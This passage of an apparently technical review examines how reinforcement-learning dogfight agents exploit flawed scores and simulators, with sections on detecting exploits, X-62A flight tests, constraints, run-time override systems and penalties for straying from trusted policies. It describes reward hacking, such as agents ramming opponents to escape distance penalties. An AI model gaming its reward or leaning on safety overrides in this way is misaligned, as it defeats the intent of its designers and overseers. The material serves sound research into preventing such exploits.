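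| Aircraft | Learned policy, suitable controller | Learned policy, F-16 controller | Rule A | Learned policy's lead over Rule A, suitable controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 31.9% | 20.9 points |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% | 3.8% | 43.6 points |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 10.6 points |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 44.3% | 35.8 points |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% | 8.8% | 23.7 points |

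The policy never won on the F-22 with the F-16 controller, but it won 80 per cent of its fights when it had a suitable controller. A failed replay can therefore result from a component around the policy, such as the controller, and is not enough to conclude that the policy's tactics exploited the F-16 flight model.

The 80 per cent does not mean that the policy's tactics were better on the F-22 either, because Rule A also won more often on that aircraft. The policy's lead over Rule A is closer to the advantage in the criterion, and it remained positive on all five aircraft. This is fairly good evidence that the tactics did not depend on a peculiarity of the F-16 model. They could still have depended on the missile model or the opponent, which were the same throughout. Sun and Tan could recover only the overall win rates from this older experiment, so nobody can check individual fights.

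A second simulator can have the same errors as the first. Pope and colleagues, Greco, and Sun and Tan all used JSBSim for their aircraft, so moving an agent between their simulators would be a poor test of the flight dynamics. Sun and Tan's simulator has a Python version and a faster C++ version, which are not numerically identical. Flying a policy in both could expose a manoeuvre that depends on rounding, but both versions use JSBSim and would share any errors in it.

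### Changing the opponent

Experimenters test a learner against opponents it hasn't seen in training to find tactics that depend on one enemy's weakness. They reserve these opponents for the final evaluation, and preferably include some that another team designed. The AlphaDogfight teams had practice rounds of this kind. According to Pope and colleagues, the opponents included agents from DARPA, one of which behaved like a cruise missile, as well as other finalists' agents and expert human pilots.

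The number of different opponents matters more than the number of fights when telling a discovery from an exploit. A thousand fights against one opponent show precisely how well a manoeuvre works against that opponent, but not against others. A manoeuvre that beats all ten opponents drawn at random from a larger group could still fail against up to 26 per cent of that group, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

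Greco's result shows why it is hard to judge an agent against only one opponent. The two agents had trained by self-play, and one came to dominate the other by 15 shots to 1.7. That margin could mean that the first agent was good, that the second was bad, or both.

A new opponent may also lose because it has never faced the manoeuvre before. Experimenters can test for this by letting people or other learners practise against the manoeuvre. One that stops working after practice may still be a discovery, but its value depends on using it before opponents learn about it.

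### What pilots recognise

Pilots can notice omissions that engineers have not listed. Dantas and colleagues showed Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots recorded fights from their long-range missile simulation, in which two aircraft flown by learned policies faced two scripted opponents. The pilots recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and changes of target as tactics from their own training.

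Nobody had programmed these tactics. The two aircraft shared a reward for the team's pointing advantage over the enemy. In earlier informal tests, agents with individual rewards had pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. The pilots' response suggests that the team reward led to sensible cooperation.

But the evidence was visual and qualitative, and Dantas and colleagues describe no comparison in which pilots judged other recordings without knowing how the agents had trained. People readily see intentions in moving objects, and two aircraft can appear to support each other by coincidence. In a stronger review, pilots would judge these recordings mixed with others of individually rewarded agents and known exploits, without being told which was which.

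Whether pilots recognise a manoeuvre is a poor test for a learner meant to find new ones, because pilots can recognise only what they already know. Suppose a learner produces 60 sound but familiar manoeuvres, 10 sound new ones and 30 exploits. If pilots approve whatever looks familiar, they might accept 55 of the familiar manoeuvres, 1 of the new ones and 3 of the exploits. About 95 per cent of what they approved would be sound, but they would have rejected nine of the ten discoveries.

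If reviewers approve only manoeuvres they recognise, they penalise genuinely new ones. Reviewers can better judge an unfamiliar manoeuvre by asking what a pilot would give up to fly it, how they would defend against it, and which assumption it depends on. The test pilots who objected to the X-31's static opponent made this kind of criticism.

### Automatic detection

A learner can produce far more policies than pilots have time to watch, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies automatically. Their detectors need a trusted policy rather than the true reward. People must have checked this policy and found it acceptable, but it need not be the best.

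The detector runs the unknown policy 5 times in the traffic simulation or 32 times in the epidemic simulation. At regular intervals, it calculates the probability that each policy would take each possible action in the situation the unknown policy has reached. It then measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical.

The researchers tried two formulas for this distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. They combined the distances from a run by taking either the mean or the range (the largest minus the smallest). A higher result means a more abnormal policy.

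The test set contained 74 policies with networks of different sizes. One of the researchers used their true reward to label 38 problematic and 36 acceptable, and the team left out ambiguous cases. The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more abnormal than a randomly chosen acceptable one; guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task and flaw in the score | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
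|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, area too small | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong measure | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. Choosing the best one for each task would give between 71 and 89 per cent, but a team would need to know which policies were problematic first. The samples were also small. The epidemic task had 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, which makes 42 pairs. The three detectors ranked 19, 25 and 37 of these correctly.

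None of the tasks involved flight. A more basic limitation in a search for new tactics is that the method measures how much a policy differs from a trusted one, and a discovery has to differ. A detector that used a conventional fighter pilot's habits as the trusted policy would flag both a sound post-stall turn and an impossible one. The trusted policy might never have flown beyond the stall, so its choices there would be a poor standard. Such a detector can help people decide which policies to examine first, but a large difference is not a reason to reject a policy.

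### The X-62A flights

Real flight is the strictest of these tests because the behaviour of the air, the engine and the control surfaces does not depend on a model. Most of the public evidence comes from the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that a computer agent can fly while safety pilots on board stand ready to take over.

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the agents' first live flights, in December 2022. Four organisations, including Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory, flew different agents against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The flights tested whether agents trained in simulation could control a real fighter, but with simulated adversaries they could not test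 how a tactic worked against a real opponent.

The team flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. It changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during them, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. The successful dogfights that followed therefore show that a team could get such agents to fly safely after repeated corrections. They did not test the agents as they first left the simulator.

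In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test in the air. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and finally to nose-to-nose passes. Kohler reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This is probably their closing speed, at which they would cover 2,000 feet in a little over a second.

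The safety pilots never had to disengage the agent during the dogfights, and the DARPA video that The War Zone quotes reports no violations of the training rules. But the software also contained "safety trips", which set limits on how the aircraft could fly and helped prevent collisions. It is hard to tell how safely the agents would have flown without these limits unless we know how often they took effect.

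Before moving to live flight, the designers also had to add limits on structural load. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rules about "how 'not to break the airplane'". (Verdict's account of the AlphaDogfight contest mentions a limit on turns, so it may describe a different simulation or a different kind of limit.) Any wins that depended on overloading the aircraft would have been exploits, but no comparison of the results before and after the change is public.

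Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, gives a more specific example in *Autonomy for the World*. During early test flights, pilots found that the company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule that tied closing speed to distance from the opponent, and the engineers added it to training. Shield AI says that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures. If they did improve, the fast approach that training had favoured was not an advantage in the air, even for hitting the target.

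Shield AI also reports that before an agent could fly, it had to win over 90 per cent of fights it started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those it started in defence. The team also checked how smoothly it flew and how accurately it aimed. In flight, it had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. These limits make testing safer, but they prevent some tests, such as trying an attack that gains its advantage by passing within 100 feet of an opponent.

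Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials cited national security in refusing to give the agents' win rate in the dogfights. Hefron argued that asking who won did not capture what the team had tested. That is reasonable for a programme about safety and trust, but without the results outsiders cannot compare a manoeuvre's advantage in flight with its advantage in simulation. Shield AI's president told The War Zone that its fighter agent won 99.9 per cent of engagements, but did not say who the opponents were or how many of the fights took place in the air.

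The agents also still had perfect information during the flights. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the X-62A's agent received data directly from the other aircraft instead of detecting it with sensors. The agent had fewer than 100 values to process, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data every second. In The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that the team had found many differences from the simulations even with "perfect state data", so those differences must have come from something other than errors in the opponent's data.

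Tests in 2026 began to remove this help. In April, during the HAVE HEAT programme, an agent on the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to intercept another aircraft (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). A parallel programme tested stronger safety rules to keep agents within limits set by their users. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, apparently from the HAVE HEAT tests. Even if all 27 succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as one in ten. An intercept is also easier than a gun attack, which requires keeping the nose within a degree of a manoeuvring target.

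Another X-62A programme compared flight with simulation directly. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that an agent for evading missiles flew over 100 test points after training on billions of simulated missions. Students at the Test Pilot School helped evaluate software that monitored how closely the agent's flying matched its simulated performance. Such a monitor could flag a manoeuvre that depends on faulty physics in the simulator, even if nobody knows which part is wrong. Lockheed Martin describes the transfer from simulation as robust, but the published account doesn't quantify the match.

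Flight tests are also moving beyond a single aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, one of several such aircraft that the Air Force is preparing for tests with multiple agents. Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform in real warfare and how far people can trust it. More aircraft will allow more trials, but the weapons will still have to be simulated when the target has a pilot on board.

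## Preventing exploits by design

Tests on a finished policy can expose an exploit, but only after the designers have spent the resources to train it. Designers can make exploits less likely before training by changing the score, the actions the learner may take, how it infers what they want, how far it may stray from known behaviour, or the simulated world it trains in. Most of these methods prevent only one of the ways a poor manoeuvre can earn a high score.

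### Rewarding only the result

Leaving out shaping rewards prevents a learner from exploiting them. DeMay and colleagues hold that a well-designed curriculum can make shaping unnecessary. Their training system tests the agent at intervals and moves it one stage closer to the real contest whenever it wins often enough. They also object that shaping fixes part of the solution in advance, which can keep a learner from finding the best policy. This objection matters more when the aim is to find new manoeuvres.

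Suppose a beginner wins one fight in 10,000 from a neutral start, but one in ten when it starts close behind an opponent that flies straight. In 1,000 fights it will probably never win from the neutral start, while the easier start will give it about 100 wins to learn from. The designers can then let the opponent turn, widen the starting angles and finally start fights from neutral. At every stage the learner scores only by winning, so it gains nothing by circling or holding a good position without firing.

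Toubman points out that the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero also received a simple reward for the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But a Go program trains on the real game, while a combat learner trains on an approximation of combat. DeMay and colleagues report strong results from a curriculum combined with self-play, but no comparison with an agent trained on a shaped reward. The main drawback is the work of building the stages, and a habit learned in an easy stage may persist. The method also cannot correct a flawed definition of winning. The definition used in the AlphaDogfight contest left out the danger of collision, so a learner rewarded only for winning would still have had an incentive to attack head-on. Potential-based shaping has the same limit, because it does not change which policies are best.

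### Patching known loopholes

When designers know of a loophole, they can stop rewarding it. In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), a simulated aircraft has to chase an opponent, keep it locked for five seconds and fire its only missile. The aircraft earns 800 points if the missile hits, and nothing for destroying its opponent by ramming. The trained agent learned to do both.

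Other terms in the formula may explain why the agent kept colliding with its opponent after the patch. At every step the aircraft loses points in proportion to its distance from the opponent and to the angle between its flight path and the opponent. Both penalties are smallest when it flies straight into the other aircraft. At the maximum range for a lock, the distance penalty is 0.3 points a step, or 450 points over a fight of 1,500 steps. If a collision ends the fight, it also ends these penalties. The patch had made missile hits score higher than collisions, as Li and colleagues intended, and they counted only missile hits as successes.

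Designers can patch only the loopholes they know about. Toubman cites an agent that learned to play Atari games from the in-game score. In one game, it found two bugs that gave it an infinitely high score, one of them previously unknown.

Suppose the intended manoeuvre scores 100 points and four loopholes score 180, 150, 120 and 90. The learner settles on the 180-point loophole. Once the designers remove it, the learner settles on the 150-point loophole in the next training run, and on the 120-point one in the run after that. After three patches the intended manoeuvre scores highest, and the last loophole does no harm unless a more capable learner finds a way to score over 100 with it. Patching can therefore succeed, but finding each loophole takes a full training run and a person who notices the problem, and the designers cannot tell from the score when they have finished.

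Patches to a score can also have side effects. Li and colleagues' formula deducts 6 points for firing, to discourage wasted missiles. This penalty need not deter a skilled agent, because a shot is worth taking whenever its chance of hitting is above 0.75 per cent. But a beginner that never hits only loses points by firing. Two of the algorithms in their comparison learned to chase the opponent but almost never fired correctly, although the researchers do not attribute this to the penalty.

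### Rewards written by language models

Language models can speed up this cycle of training, inspecting and rewriting. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes Eureka, a system from Nvidia. Eureka gives a language model the simulator's code and prompts it for a batch of reward formulas. It trains learners on these formulas and returns the training statistics to the model, which revises the most promising ones.

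*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) cites a self-correcting version of this approach that raised the success rate in a car-racing task from 9 to 74 per cent. *From Ideal Motion to Flight-Executable Communications* (2026) used rewards written by a language model to position a team of drones that provide radio coverage. The model's initial formula improved the use of the radio spectrum, but feedback on individual drones showed that their rewards did not reflect what each one contributed. The drones' position errors still fell slowly in the first round of revision, but were nearly zero by the second.

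The feedback on individual drones is the valuable part, because it exposed a fault that the team's overall result had hidden. But people must still give Eureka a measure of good performance to compare formulas. If that measure is the win rate under the AlphaDogfight rules, the search will favour formulas that teach head-on attacks more efficiently. The search can also be slow, since five rounds of ten formulas take 50 training runs, and Pope and colleagues needed up to a month to train a flying policy.

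### Penalties and constraints

A learner penalised for dangerous behaviour will still choose it if the gain outweighs the penalty. A constraint sets a limit on the behaviour and rules out any policy that exceeds it, whatever the gain. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy with a return of 90 and a cost of 12 to one with a return of 70 and a cost of 5. The cost limit is 8, so only the second policy is allowed, despite its lower return. In a dogfight, the cost could be the number of seconds spent within 500 feet of another aircraft.

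| How the designers treat the cost | Aggressive policy | Cautious policy | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 90 | 70 | Aggressive |
| Penalty of 2 per unit | 66 | 60 | Aggressive |
| Penalty of 3 per unit | 54 | 55 | Cautious |
| Penalty of 3, after the aggressive return rises to 100 | 64 | 55 | Aggressive |
| Limit of 8 units | Not allowed | 70 | Cautious |

A penalty of 3 is enough only until the learner finds a way to score more from close passes. Under the limit, the aggressive policy is forbidden even if its return rises to 1,000.

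Constrained reinforcement learning usually enforces such a limit by adjusting the penalty automatically. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) gives the standard Lagrangian form:

minimise over policies, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −return + λ × (cost − budget)

λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of cost. It rises while the cost is over budget and falls while the cost is under. Suppose that λ starts at 2 and each update adds a tenth of the excess. The aggressive policy is 4 units over budget, so λ rises to 2.4, 2.8 and then 3.2, when the cautious policy becomes the better choice. Until then, the learner exceeds the budget, which does little harm in simulation but could be fatal in a real aircraft.

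This method also limits only the average cost. A learner that used the aggressive policy in three fights out of seven and the cautious one in the other four would have an average cost of exactly 8 and a return of about 79. It would get a higher return than the cautious policy alone, but would exceed the limit whenever it used the aggressive one.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a planner that faces two equally likely situations, A and B. A risky plan earns 1.0 and breaks a limit 60 per cent of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and breaks a limit 10 per cent of the time in B but never in A. Standing down earns 0.3 and is always safe.

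| Rule | Plan in A | Plan in B | Mean reward | Violations in the worse situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% |
| At most 5% on average | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| At most 5% in each situation | Cautious | Stand down | 0.55 | 0% |
| At most 5% in each, but the learner cannot prove the cautious plan safe | Stand down | Stand down | 0.30 | 0% |

The last row is a serious drawback for a learner that is supposed to explore. A plan needs at least 59 trials without a violation to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it breaks a limit at most 5 per cent of the time. A learner that avoids every doubtful plan never runs those trials, so its perfect safety record doesn't show whether a good plan existed.

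Bagci and colleagues tested several learners on planning air strikes in a commercial wargame, with 8,000 training missions each. An unconstrained learner earned the most reward but broke a limit in 44 per cent of its test missions. A learner constrained only on average could meet its budget overall and still break the limit almost four times too often in a single scenario. Their method, which lets the learner choose only plans that pass a separate, calibrated risk check, was the only one whose estimated violation rate stayed at or below 5 per cent in every scenario. It earned about as much reward as the best of the other constrained learners. Each learner made one decision per mission, so the result may not carry over to a policy that acts 50 times a second.

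Constraints also work only for dangers somebody has listed. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. A separation limit would have prevented Heron's near-collisions. But Feldt's brake controllers already had limits on every force he cared about, and a faulty number satisfied all of them.

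### Systems that override the policy

A run-time assurance system checks every action just before the aircraft carries it out and replaces any that would lead to danger. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works on this principle. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give the rule for the simplest kind:

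- If the policy's action would keep the aircraft inside the safe set, the aircraft carries it out.
- Otherwise, a backup controller flies the aircraft.

The safe set has to be smaller than the set of permitted states. An aircraft at 1,100 feet is above a hard deck at 1,000 feet, but if it is diving at 500 feet per second, no control input can keep it there. With an upward acceleration of five times gravity, it would lose about 780 feet before levelling out, so the override has to act at about 1,780 feet or higher. Designers can calculate this boundary in advance, or the system can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step to check whether it would still work. A gentler override makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the aircraft safe.

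A learner that trains with an override can come to depend on it. If the policy orders a dive and the override pulls the aircraft up, a learner that credits the good result to the dive will learn that diving near the ground is safe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes an exercise on why the part of the learner that estimates future reward should learn from the action the aircraft performed. Designers can also subtract points each time the override intervenes.

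Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and tested them with the override on and off. They conclude that agents trained with an override always risk becoming dependent on it, and that a well-defined reward remains essential. When they corrected unfair comparisons in earlier studies of safe learning, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

Leaving the override out of training can make a policy perform worse. *FAITH* (2026) found that a policy trained without its safety filter earned a lower return because it had not adapted to the filter's corrections. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the override and its associated penalty from a simulated quadrotor's training roughly tripled one measure of its deviation, from 2.33 to 6.99. The experiment does not show how much of that increase came from removing the override alone. Including a filter can, however, slow training. In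 *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), training with the full set of filter-related changes took five times as long, although a simpler type of filter could be much faster.

Overrides suit a search for new manoeuvres better than most methods, because the learner can try anything inside the boundary. But the boundary has to be in the right place. An override that kept every aircraft below its stall angle would have prevented the learner from finding any post-stall manoeuvres for the X-31.

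### Treating the written score as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the idea that designers write a score with particular situations in mind. The score is then good evidence of what they want in those situations and poor evidence about any others. Instead of maximising it literally, the learner estimates which true objectives could have led a competent designer to write it:

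P(written score | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written score produces in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true objective. If two objectives would have led to the same behaviour in training, the written score cannot be used to tell them apart, so both stay possible.

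Suppose no two aircraft came close to each other in the designers' test fights, so their score has no term for near misses. The true weight on a near miss could be −10, 0 or +10. A head-on attack earns 5 points for damage and involves one near miss, while an attack from behind earns 3 points and involves none.

| True weight on a near miss | Head-on attack | Attack from behind |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 3 |
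| 0, as in the written score | 5 | 3 |
| +10 | 15 | 3 |

The head-on attack beats the attack from behind by 5 to 3 when the score is read literally, and also on average if the three weights are equally likely. Uncertainty alone therefore does not make the learner careful, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the plan with the best worst case, which is the attack from behind.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a small grid world. The designer's score rewarded reaching a target and ranked dirt above grass. The training map had no lava, but the test map was 5 per cent lava. An agent that maximised the score as written often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even without a sensor specifically for lava. The method did much worse when the score depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

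The method protects against dangers that first appear after training, but many exploits of a combat score already appear during training. If the written score produces head-on attacks in the training simulator, the formula treats them as behaviour that a competent designer probably wanted. The method therefore helps only if the designers first check and approve the behaviour in training. The agent's caution also hinders a search for new manoeuvres. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as dangers such as lava, and suggest that it ask the designer about such cases.

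A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets designers write a separate score for each training environment and combines the scores as independent evidence. For a dogfight, they could write one for neutral starts, one for defence and one for flight near the ground, instead of balancing all three in a single formula. The method needs a lot of computation because it must estimate how well many alternative scores would have worked.

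### Learning from demonstrations and preferences

Designers who cannot define the behaviour they want may still be able to demonstrate it. Dantas and colleagues report that 30 expert flights were enough for sequence models to reproduce a demanding manoeuvre, even with incomplete information about the aircraft's state. Pure imitation limits exploits because the learner copies actions instead of trying to raise a score, but this also means it cannot go far beyond its examples.

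Li and colleagues trained a learner that copies an expert whenever it estimates that the expert's action would earn more reward than its own, and otherwise pursues the reward. The expert examples were 20 successful fights by the simulator's scripted pilot. The table gives the share of fights in which each learner hit the opponent with its missile, averaged over the best results from four runs.

| Learner | Opponent flies straight | Opponent weaves | Opponent circles |
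|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation and reward | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Reward alone, TD3 algorithm | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Reward alone, SAC algorithm | 99% | 98.5% | 76% |
| Imitation alone | 100% | 73% | 65% |

The combined method builds on TD3, so the first two rows suggest a large benefit from the expert's examples. But SAC did well on two of the three tasks without examples, and the opponents only flew set patterns. The rule for when to copy the expert is also a weakness against exploits. If an exploit earns more points than the expert's action, the learner stops copying just when the expert's example would be most useful.

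Preference learning asks less of the expert, who only has to say which of two flights is better. The system then fits a score to the answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(expert prefers flight A to flight B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

With β at 1, the expert prefers the higher-scoring flight 73 per cent of the time when it leads by one point, and 88 per cent when it leads by two. Given enough answers, the system can infer the scores.

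In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found that hand-written rewards for drone acrobatics agreed with human judgement only 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Their method trains several preference models and uses their disagreement to guide exploration. It reached 88.4 per cent of the performance of a learner with a shaped reward, against 55.2 per cent for a standard preference method, and the manoeuvres worked on a real drone without further training. The shaped reward is an odd benchmark, though, if hand-written rewards agree so poorly with human judgement.

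According to *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019), the developers of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X used expert preferences to balance competing objectives. But *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) replaced pilots with simulated evaluators whose preferences depended only on quantities that the learner could measure. This tests the mathematics fairly but gives little evidence of how consistently pilots would judge.

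A score fitted to pilots' preferences can match what the designers intend for flights like those the pilots have compared. But pilots' preferences cannot reveal a simulator error that looks like good flying, and pilots may mark down a sound manoeuvre because it looks strange. A learner can also still search for flights that the fitted score rates too highly.

### Staying close to known behaviour

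Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers usually choose a score because it works for the behaviour they know. In the traffic simulation, for example, higher average speeds are correlated with shorter journeys, but not when a learner stops cars on the slip road, which drivers rarely do. The researchers therefore train a learner to raise the score while staying close to a trusted base policy.

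They compare policies by occupancy, the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action. Their measure of the difference, chi-squared, is

χ² = sum of (new share² ÷ base share) − 1

and the learner maximises

return − λ × √χ², where λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the score, and r is the correlation between the score and the true objective, both under the base policy. If r is 1, the score is perfect and the penalty disappears. As the correlation weakens, the learner has to stay closer to the base policy.

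Suppose a base policy spends 95 per cent of its attacking time behind the opponent and 5 per cent head-on. If σ is 1 and r is 0.6, λ is 0.8. Raising the head-on share to 10 per cent gives a χ² of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.18. Raising it to 50 per cent gives a χ² of 4.26 and a penalty of 1.65. Any time spent on something the base policy never does makes the penalty infinite.

Their theorem shows that if the return improves by more than the penalty, the true objective has improved too, but such an improvement is not guaranteed to exist. The table gives the true result in five tasks, as the median of five runs at the best penalty strength. Higher values are better.

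| Task | Base policy | Flawed score alone | Flawed score with the penalty | True objective as the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

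Every learner ended up far worse than its base policy without the penalty, and better with it. The penalty recovered more than 80 per cent of the possible improvement in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only 11 per cent in the epidemic task.

Comparing occupancy, and not just actions, matters because a policy can take almost the same actions as the base policy and still lead to very different states. In the diabetes task, the flawed score counted the cost of insulin, while the true objective was the patient's health. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in actions did not improve on the base policy in this task.

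The table overstates how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the true objective. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that designers cannot do this when that objective is unknown. They also found that the trained policies still reached some situations the base policy never visits. The method estimates occupancy with a second network, which had not been trained enough to recognise these situations. Training that network more reduced the problem.

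Liu and colleagues instead train the learner for the worst true objective consistent with the correlation. Their method did better than the original under worst-case objectives and stayed competitive on the actual ones. Designers still have to estimate r, and there is no established way to do so.

Penalising a learner for departing from a base policy conflicts with the search for new manoeuvres, because a novelty score rewards behaviour far from anything seen before. If the base policy never flew beyond the stall, every post-stall turn would get an infinite penalty, even if the turn was sound.

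A broader base policy reduces the conflict. If that policy spent 1 per cent of its time beyond the stall, a learner that spent 10 per cent there would have a χ² of only 0.82. Designers could also penalise only selected quantities, such as altitude and separation, and leave tactics unpenalised. But they would have to know in advance where they want novelty, and the learner could still find an exploit in the part they left unpenalised.

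### Varying the simulator and the opponents

Designers can make exploits less reliable without changing the score. If they randomly vary the aircraft's weight, control delay or sensor errors from one fight to the next, a manoeuvre that needs one exact value will often fail.

Suppose an exploit scores 100 points when the controls respond within 20 milliseconds and zero otherwise, while a sound manoeuvre always scores 60. In a simulator without delay, training favours the exploit. If the delay varies uniformly between 0 and 100 milliseconds, the exploit works in a fifth of fights and averages 20 points, so training favours the sound manoeuvre.

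Randomising works only for quantities that somebody has thought to vary. Varying the aircraft's weight, for example, would not have stopped a brake controller that returned not-a-number from getting a perfect score. Randomising can also hide a fault without repairing it. If a simulator checks for missile hits too rarely, randomising the timing of the checks would stop a learner from planning its dodge around them, but many perfectly aimed missiles would still miss. If the range of variation is too wide, the learner may give up a manoeuvre that works well in the real aircraft because it fails in variants that will never be flown.

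Sun and Tan's missile simulator can pick a different aircraft type for each fight, but the policy in their transfer test had trained only on the F-16, so its results are not evidence about training on a mix of aircraft types.

Varying the opponents discourages, in the same way, tactics that exploit one enemy's weakness. Pope and colleagues' agents began against easy scripted opponents. Once an agent was winning more than half its fights, the team added harder opponents, including its own earlier agents and imitations of competitors' agents. Besides self-play, the team used thirty opponents in all. After 100 fights against each, the system gave more fights to the opponents that were harder for the agent, while keeping each opponent's share between 0.2 and 11.7 per cent.

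The lower limit guards against forgetting. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, an agent that no longer meets an old opponent can lose the ability to beat it. DeMay and colleagues' self-play system also keeps its earlier agents as opponents. It rates them with the Elo system from chess and chooses the stronger ones more often, so the current agent mostly fights opponents near its own level. DeMay and colleagues consider both closely matched opponents and variety necessary.

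Neither team published a comparison with a smaller pool, so the benefit of thirty opponents over five is unknown. The evidence that variety helps is better in *StarCraft II*, where policies that could not see the enemy failed when armies and starting positions were randomised. Training against a pool can also discard a useful tactic. A tactic that wins every fight against one type of aircraft but loses to the other 29 opponents will score badly in training, even if an air force expects to meet that one type.
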